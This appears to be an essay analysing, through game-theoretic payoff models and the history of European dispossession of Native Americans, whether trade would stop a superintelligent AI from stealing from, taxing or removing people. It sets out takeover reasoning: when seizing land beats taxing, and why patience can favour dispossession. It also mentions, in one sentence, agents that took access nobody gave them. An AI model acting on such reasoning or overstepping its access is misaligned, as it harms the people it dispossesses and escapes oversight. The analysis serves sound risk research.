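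If people would lose 80 by responding, they would put up with the theft and the AI would steal. Even a severe punishment therefore deters theft only if it is worth carrying out afterward. Thompson notes that people may tolerate small harms from AI, just as societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much. His game has only one theft, though, and an AI could steal repeatedly. If people lost 30 from each theft and 40 from each response, they would lose more by responding to a single theft than by putting up with it, but they would lose 300 over ten thefts. They would have to punish early thefts at a loss to discourage later ones.

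Thompson argues that even an AI with strange goals would respond to punishment, because it would look for the most efficient way to get what it needs. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI systems sometimes take access nobody gave them. But those agents weren't choosing between buying and stealing, so the incident is weak evidence about which a superintelligence would prefer.

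Salib and Goldstein (2026), a legal scholar and a philosopher, propose giving AIs the legal rights to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. Without such rights, they argue, AIs and people may each attack for fear that the other will attack first. The rights would give both sides reason to expect gains from dealing with each other repeatedly. Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights are "not a panacea" and identify many ways a catastrophic conflict could still arise.

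The AI may become too powerful for people to punish. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) examines conflict with AI of roughly human ability and argues that sudden jumps in AI capability would make it hard for the two sides to strike a credible bargain. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) defines a commitment problem as the inability to make credible threats or promises, and suggests that peace among great powers may depend on avoiding abrupt shifts in power.

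Suppose people and an AI share an output of 100 a year for ten years. Either side can start a fight, in which each side loses 10 and the winner gets all the output from then on. This year each side has an even chance of winning, but from next year the AI has a 95% chance. If people fight now, they can expect 490 (half of 1,000, minus 10). If they wait, the AI can expect 845 from fighting next year (95% of 900, minus 10). It will not settle for less, which leaves people at most 55 of the last nine years' output. Even if the AI gave them all of this year's output to keep the peace, they would end up with at most 155, which is less than the 490 they can expect from fighting now.

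People would therefore do better to attack this year. An even split for all ten years would give each side 500, more than either can expect from a war, but nothing would make the AI keep to the split once it was stronger. Goldstein also expects each side to misjudge the other, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. He suggests measuring capabilities better, capping improvements, designing AIs to resemble people, and letting them take part in democratic institutions.

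### Skimming and taxing

In Thompson's second case, the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but other equally strong AIs control neighbouring areas. People can move to one of these areas and take some of their capacity to produce zinc with them. The local AI therefore has a reason to "skim", taking part of what people produce but leaving enough that they stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

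In the third case, there is only one AI, or the AIs collude, and people have no alternative. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson's account of predatory rulers. If the AI takes everything, people have little reason to keep producing as much, so it has an "encompassing interest" in leaving them enough to keep working. It taxes them instead and gives nothing in return.

The AI's choice is the same in both cases. Let S be what it gains by taking everything once, T what it gets each year by skimming or taxing, and s what it gets each year after it has taken everything. Its discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 for how much it values next year relative to this year. At a δ of 0.74, for example, it values 100 units next year as much as 74 units now. Its two options are worth

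taxing every year = T / (1 − δ)

taking everything = S + δ × s / (1 − δ)

Taxing is at least as good if

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 5, the AI taxes people when δ is at least 70/95, or about 0.74.

| Discount factor | Value of taxing every year | Value of taking everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60 | 105 |
| 0.74 | 115 | 114 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 145 |
| 0.99 | 3,000 | 595 |

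Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it could back itself up and has no natural lifespan, so most of its existence would lie in the future. He warns against proposals to build AIs that care only about the near future. Supporters hope such AIs would be less likely to seek power or resist shutdown, but Thompson argues that a powerful one would have more reason to take everything at once.

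Even a long-lived AI could still be impatient, however. If it could increase its holdings by 50% a year, a unit taken now would become 1.5 units by next year. It would then value a unit next year at no more than two-thirds of a unit now, which is below the threshold of 0.74. Similarly, if rivals had a 30% chance each year of taking over the area, the AI's discount factor would be at most 0.7.

Thompson's AI never trades in either case. He ranks its payoffs as S > T > s > E, where E is what it gains by buying zinc at the market price. It gains less from buying than from any other option, including continuing to rob people who have already lost everything. So the AI's gain from trade does not protect people here. They keep part of their output because the AI wants them to produce more for it to take next year.

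In the second case, how much people keep depends on how much the rival AIs would take. If the least greedy rival takes 20 a year and moving costs the equivalent of 10 a year, the local AI can take almost 30 before people leave. People are better off than under a single AI only if some rival takes less than a single AI would. Thompson suggests that a rival might take less because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. People who flee also have to leave their land behind, and a rival that has no use for their work might not let them in.

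If there were only one AI, Thompson thinks it might limit itself, for instance with a fixed tax schedule, fair procedures before it takes anything, or a cap on its share. People who trusted these limits would produce more, and the AI might gain more from the extra output than it gave up. But no one could enforce the limits, so people would have reason to trust them only as long as the AI valued their future output more than what it could seize immediately.

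Thompson accepts that his reasoning also applies to a slave-owner. A patient AI would feed and educate its slaves and give them medical care if this increased what it could take from them over time, and it would have no reason for gratuitous cruelty. This protection may not extend to everyone, because the model treats humanity as a single producer. If a person needs 30 a year to live, the AI can take up to 20 from someone who produces 50, but it would have to provide at least 20 to keep alive someone too ill to produce more than 10.

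### When the land is worth more without the people

The patience condition protects people only if s is smaller than T. Thompson argues that it is, because people who have lost everything will produce less. But an AI that has taken everything also has their land, mines and power stations, which it could use itself.

If it could earn 40 a year from them, the condition would require δ to be at least 70/60, or about 1.17. A discount factor cannot exceed 1, so no amount of patience would protect people.

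| What the AI earns each year after taking everything | Discount factor at which it would tax people instead |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 or more |
| 20 | 0.88 or more |
| 28 | 0.97 or more |
| 30 or more | None |

Patience now makes things worse for people, because the more the AI cares about the future, the more it gains by taking the land instead of taxing it. With s at 40 and a discount factor of 0.9, taking everything is worth 460 to the AI and taxing is worth 300. At a discount factor of 0.99, the figures are 4,060 and 3,000.

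In the cat video example, the difference is much larger. If the AI took every video a person made, it would get 100 a day, but it could make 50,000 with the person's energy, so s is 500 times the highest possible T. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* guessed at less extreme advantages for a superintelligence. It might get three times as much electricity as people do from the same sunlight, or more than ten times the crops from the same area by growing them indoors. A tax cannot take more than people produce and has to leave them enough to live on, so even a threefold advantage would make s larger than T, unless running the AI's equipment used up most of the difference.

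For Thompson's condition to hold, the AI has to get more from taxing people's land than it would if it took the land. This could be true if the AI did not yet have the machines to work the land, if people produced something it could not make, or if it already had more land than it could use.

It could also be true if removing people were expensive, since force can cost even a stronger party more than a bargain. If mosquitoes could keep a bargain, people might find it cheaper to supply them with livestock blood than to exterminate them. Suppose extermination would cost 500 once and the blood would cost 20 a year. At a discount factor of 0.95, supplying blood forever costs the equivalent of 400 today, so the bargain is cheaper. For a more patient party with a discount factor of 0.98, it costs the equivalent of 1,000, and extermination is cheaper. An AI would likewise bear the cost of removing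 people once and the cost of leaving them their land every year, so a patient AI is again the one more likely to remove them.

### Payment in advance

In Thompson's fourth case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. This might happen if many superintelligences each had weak control over the same people. Thompson adapts the case from the economist Peter Leeson's study of bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

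People move first. If they produce a large surplus, the AI steals it. They therefore produce only enough to live on, which makes robbing them hardly worth the effort. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay people before they produce it, because it cannot steal zinc that does not exist yet. They deliver the zinc later, and if they don't, the AI takes whatever they have.

Suppose the AI would gain 100 by stealing a surplus, 20 by buying zinc, 15 by ignoring people and using its effort elsewhere, and 5 by robbing people who have only enough to live on. Because the zinc arrives later, the AI multiplies its gain of 20 by a discount factor β. It pays in advance if

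β ≥ 15 / 20 = 0.75

If β is 0.8, the purchase is worth 16 and the AI pays. If β is 0.7, the purchase is worth only 14, so the AI ignores people and they remain at subsistence.

This is the only one of the three cases without sanctions in which the AI buys anything. Thompson says people are worse off in this case than under an AI that taxes them, but those who sell their zinc in advance get the full price for it, while taxed people get nothing for what they give up.

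The bargain depends on limits to what the AI can do. Thompson assumes it can steal from people, trade with them or ignore them, but not force them to work. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that if people could make better use of sunlight than a superintelligence, the superintelligence could probably force them to do it. In the comments, the author added that it would more likely neither want to trade nor care enough about human output to force anyone. The AI might also take back tools or machinery it had given as payment, though not food that people had already eaten.

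People would also have to coordinate, since anyone who built up a surplus would give the AI something to steal. The low payoff from robbing people at subsistence again excludes the value of their land. If the AI could earn 40 from the land, it would take the land instead of paying for zinc or leaving people alone.

### An AI that can build its own producers

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. But the example with an income of 40 a year shows that even a perfectly patient AI can take everything if it has a better use for what people own.

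Thompson relies on comparative advantage to explain why a superintelligence would value human output at all. In a footnote, he argues that its processing power might be better used for interstellar engineering or designing nanomachines than for mundane work, so it would benefit from leaving zinc mining to people. This is a good reason for the AI not to devote much thought to mining. But it could also build machines that mine zinc with very little processing power, and it would then compare those machines with people.

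Suppose a person mines 10 tonnes of zinc a year and uses up the equivalent of 8 tonnes in food, energy and other needs. The AI can tax at most 2 tonnes. A machine on the same site also mines 10 tonnes but uses up only 1, which leaves 9 for the AI. If building the machine takes the equivalent of 30 tonnes, the extra 7 tonnes a year make up for that in a little over four years. The AI would build the machine if its discount factor were above about 0.81, and otherwise keep taxing the person. It could use the tax to help build the machine.

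The AI would have to remove the person only if there were no room for both. If it had plenty of other sites, it could build machines there and go on collecting the 2 tonnes. Once sites or energy became scarce, the person would be producing 2 tonnes a year with resources that could yield 9.

Human output would matter most to an AI that could not yet replace the people who ran its mines, power stations and chip factories. Killing those people would cut off its own supplies, much as an invader loses by destroying a country's workforce. This protection would last only until the AI could build and maintain replacements itself, and an AI that planned ahead would have a reason to reach that point sooner.

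Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to steal, but it might still harm them, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to pollute less if the agreement were cheap enough to define and enforce, and that the greater the harm, the more they would want to find a way to pay. But greater harm does not give them anything the AI wants. If pollution had ruined their farmland and the AI had no use for their work, they would have nothing to offer.

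## Trade and dispossession in North America

Europeans and Native Americans traded for more than three centuries, by the end of which Europeans and their descendants held nearly all the land. Yudkowsky used this history against the argument from comparative advantage in his essay about sunlight, published by MIRI. He wrote that Ricardo's law does not imply that Europeans would gain more by trading peacefully and leaving Native Americans their land, because "Their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on."

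In a forum discussion of the same argument, one writer claimed that Europeans had not traded much with Native Americans, which a commenter called wildly mistaken. Europeans bought many furs and deerskins, Massachusetts at times accepted wampum (shell beads) as legal money, and the United States bought large tracts of land from tribes. The writer replied that the trade was minor compared with the theft. Both could be right, since Europeans could trade a great deal and still take land. For the argument about AI, the important question is whether trade gave Europeans a reason not to take the land.

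### The fur trade

The fur trade came close to meeting the conditions of Ricardo's theorem. European fishermen off Newfoundland began it by trading knives and cloth for pelts, and it grew when beaver-felt hats became fashionable in the late sixteenth century. The best pelts came from places with severe winters, and Europeans relied on Native hunters to supply them. In 1670 the English crown chartered the Hudson's Bay Company, which built posts along the bay and waited for Native traders to come. French traders instead went inland to meet the hunters.

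The economic historians Carlos and Lewis used the company's accounts to work out what each side received. At the official prices, seven beaver pelts bought a blanket and four bought a gallon of brandy. In 1740, Native traders at York Factory, the company's largest post, spent 44% of their earnings on producer goods such as guns, powder and knives, 24% on tobacco and alcohol, 23% on other luxuries, mainly cloth, and 9% on household goods. The alcohol came to no more than ten small drinks a year for each adult in the region. In London, a beaver pelt sold for about 5 shillings in the 1710s and more than 12 in the 1750s. At the later price, York Factory's intake of 18,000 pelts a year was worth about £11,000.

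Hunters earned more when buyers competed, like the cook in the example of meals and components. An index of what they received for furs at Fort Albany, another of the company's posts, stayed near 70 from 1713 to 1731. It jumped to 81 in 1732, when European prices were rising and a French trader had moved into the area. Native traders played the English and French off against each other. After merging with its main rival in 1821, the company had no serious competition until the late 1840s. eCampusOntario's *Economies prior to the late 20th Century* points out that the company also paid in credit at its own posts, which kept hunters from shopping around.

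Carlos and Lewis estimate that commerce took up no more than a quarter of Native labour in the eighteenth century. Most of the rest went to hunting, gathering and preparing food. The company sent no food to trade and bought fish and fowl from Native suppliers. For about two hundred years, Native people in the region therefore kept their land and gained from a trade they could live without. The company made its money from furs and had little use for the land without the hunters.

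After Confederation in 1867, Canada's government wanted the southern plains for farmers. In 1871 the Swampy Cree and Chippewa ceded 52,400 square miles in two treaties, according to Plains Humanities. In return they got a reserve, a school, farm implements, $3 per person and another $3 per person each year.

By then furs also gave Native hunters less bargaining power. Higher prices in the eighteenth century had led hunters to take too many beaver. Native custom allowed hungry outsiders to kill game on another group's territory, so a hunter who spared an animal could not count on finding it later. Fort Albany took in about 19,000 beaver pelts a year from 1700 to 1720, but only 3,600 in 1770. In the nineteenth century, silk replaced beaver in fashionable men's hats, so London's demand for beaver fell even though Native hunters were still better at trapping them than anyone there.

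### When settlers prefer to buy

Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, asked why the United States mostly bought land from tribes at first and mostly fought them later. In their model, described in The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, each side weighs what it would lose by fighting against what it would give up by negotiating. War destroys lives and property, so both sides can usually do better by agreeing on a price. The price depends on what each side expects to happen if they fight.

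Suppose a piece of land is worth $1,000 both to settlers and to the tribe that lives on it. If they fought, each side would have an even chance of winning the land, and the fight would cost the settlers $200 and the tribe $50. The settlers could therefore expect $300 from a fight ($500 minus $200), and the tribe could expect $450. Negotiating would cost the settlers $150, so they would pay up to $550 for the land, which would leave them with the same $300. The tribe would sell for anything above $450.

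| Settlers' chance of winning | Who pays the settlers' $200 | What settlers expect from a fight | Most they would pay the tribe | Least the tribe would accept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Settlers | $300 | $550 | $450 | Sale |
| 90% | Settlers | $700 | $150 | $50 | Sale at a much lower price |
| 90% | Taxpayers | $900 | Nothing | $50 | War |

In the second row, greater strength makes the land cheaper without causing a war. In the third row, the settlers attack because someone else bears the cost. The war costs the two sides $250 in total, while negotiating a purchase would have cost only $150, but the settlers are better off fighting.

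Anderson and McChesney thought that something like this happened in the United States in the mid-nineteenth century. Before then, settlers who wanted land had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. After the Mexican War of 1846–48, and even more after the Civil War, a standing army did the fighting at taxpayers' expense. Professional soldiers also stood to gain promotions and larger budgets from war.

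If the cost of negotiating rose from $150 to $300, settlers in the second row would also fight. Anderson and McChesney argued that eastern tribes, who farmed, had clear claims to their land, while settlers found it harder to establish who could sell the hunting grounds of the Plains. A tribe might also refuse to sell because it valued its land more than settlers did. If the land in the first row were worth $2,000 to the tribe, it would want at least $950, and the settlers would not pay that.

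### Treaties and battles

Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes a newspaper summary of Anderson and McChesney's evidence, which describes three periods. In each decade from 1790 to 1840, the United States signed far more treaties with tribes than it fought battles with them. Over the next thirty years, battles outnumbered treaties. After the Civil War, the number of battles rose sharply and treaties ceased. ICLE's *Raid or Trade?* puts the end of the first period at about 1830.

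Anderson estimated in a 1995 book that the Mexican War led to almost 11 more battles a year with Native Americans and the Civil War to about 25 more (reported in Birzer, 2017, *Terry Anderson's SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)*). The total of about 36 is plausible, since Access Genealogy counts 1,065 actions between regular troops and Native Americans from 1866 to 1891, or about 41 a year.

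It is harder to show that the army caused the increase, because the Mexican War also brought the United States a vast territory, most of which its inhabitants had never sold, and settlers and gold prospectors soon began to cross it. The end of treaties is also partly a matter of definition, since Congress stopped making them in 1871 but went on approving land agreements with tribes as ordinary laws.

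The early period was also less peaceful than it appears in Anderson and McChesney's comparison, which counts removal treaties as trade. An 1830 law let the president offer eastern tribes land beyond the Mississippi in exchange for their own. The army then escorted most of them west during the 1830s, and many died on the way.

### Buying land under pressure

Kades, in *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, accepts that the United States took little land by direct force, but he does not accept that it had to choose between raiding and trading. He argues that colonists, and later Americans, used whatever mix of purchase, threat and settlement cost them least. War was expensive, so they seldom relied on it. Disease and the loss of game caused much of the dispossession at little cost to them.

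Disease killed a large part of the Native population, often before settlers arrived in large numbers. Settlers spread more disease and thinned the game that nearby tribes lived on. This weakened the tribes' resistance and made the land less valuable to them. If the land in the first row of the table were worth $400 to the tribe instead of $1,000, the least it would accept would fall from $450 to $150.

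The law also limited what tribes could get for their land. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court confirmed that only the federal government could acquire land from them. Settlers therefore could not bid against one another the way fur buyers sometimes did, and the government could offer little more than the least a tribe would accept.

Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, add violence before the bargaining starts. In their model, settlers choose how much violence to use, the tribe chooses how much to resist, and the settlers then make an offer. If the tribe refuses, they go to war. They find that settlers use violence to lower the price even when both sides would rather make a deal than fight. They support this with historical examples rather than a statistical test. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity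 of force*, studied the treaties themselves and concluded that the government used its military strength to reduce the prices it paid.

In Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo's model, settlers are also more likely to buy the land if the tribe depends on the settlers' economy, because the tribe then values what the settlers offer. Trade could therefore make dispossession easier. In 1803 President Thomas Jefferson told William Henry Harrison, the governor of the Indiana Territory, that he would be glad to see influential Native Americans run up debts at government trading posts, because they would then give up land to pay those debts.

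By the twentieth century the U.S. government had paid about $800 million for tribal land, according to *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*. If that paid for all of the roughly 2.6 million square miles that tribes ceded, the average price was about 48 cents an acre. On the central and northern Great Plains, the average was ten cents. The Santee Sioux sold 24 million acres in Minnesota in 1851, but the government did not pay them as promised. When their crops failed in 1862, they fought to take the land back and lost, and the government hanged 38 of them.

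Canada fought far fewer battles on its plains than the United States did, but paid for land on similar terms. The tribes on the Canadian plains also ended up on reserves.

### Nations that held out

Some nations kept their independence for a long time because they were hard to conquer. The Comanches dominated the southern Plains for about a century. They traded horses, raided deep into Mexico, and surrendered only in 1875, as hunters were wiping out the bison they lived on. Farther north, smallpox killed many people between 1837 and 1840, but in the 1850s the American government still needed permission from tribes to build a railway across their land, according to the Montana Historical Society.

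After the American Revolution, an alliance of nations in the Ohio Country held off the new republic for about a decade. In 1791 it destroyed an American force in a battle known as the Battle of a Thousand Slain. Wooster notes that many Americans had regarded a large standing army as a burden on taxpayers and a threat to liberty. Windisch (2018) argues that the defeat convinced them they needed one. The new army beat the alliance in 1794, and the following year the nations ceded most of present-day Ohio.

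Rivalry between the European powers also helped Native nations. Before Britain conquered New France in 1763, a nation that disliked British terms could often turn to the French. Rival AIs give people a similar alternative in Thompson's second case. After 1763, many nations in the region had only one European power to deal with.

These cases support Yudkowsky's narrow claim more than the broader one that the two sides hardly traded. Trade could go on for generations while Native peoples kept control of the land, and Europeans had a reason to keep trading where the hunters' work was worth more to them than any other use of the land. Where farmers wanted the land, trade did not stop them from taking it, though a tribe's military strength could delay them or raise the price.

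### Settlers and AI

In some ways, people facing a superintelligence might be worse off than Native Americans were. Settlers had moral scruples, though they often ignored them. Kades quotes an eighteenth-century jurist who praised the Puritans for buying land that their royal charter had already given them. Settlers also needed Native hunters and guides at first, and they could not win every battle. An AI might have no such scruples and no early period of weakness, and it could copy itself much faster than settlers could arrive.

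In other ways, people might be better off than Native nations were. Settlers wanted fertile land, which was usually where Native people already lived. An AI does not need soil or rain and might prefer deserts, cold regions or space, unless it wanted all the sunlight, as in Yudkowsky's example. An AI would not necessarily bring anything like smallpox, which weakened Native nations whatever Europeans intended. People also start with the land, the power stations and the chip factories. They build the AIs, while Native nations had no say in how Europeans were brought up or governed.

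The argument about the standing army applies only partly to AI. Settlers could start wars that taxpayers paid for, but a single AI would have to use its own resources to fight, so it might be more careful about starting a war. That would protect people only if fighting them took a lot of resources.
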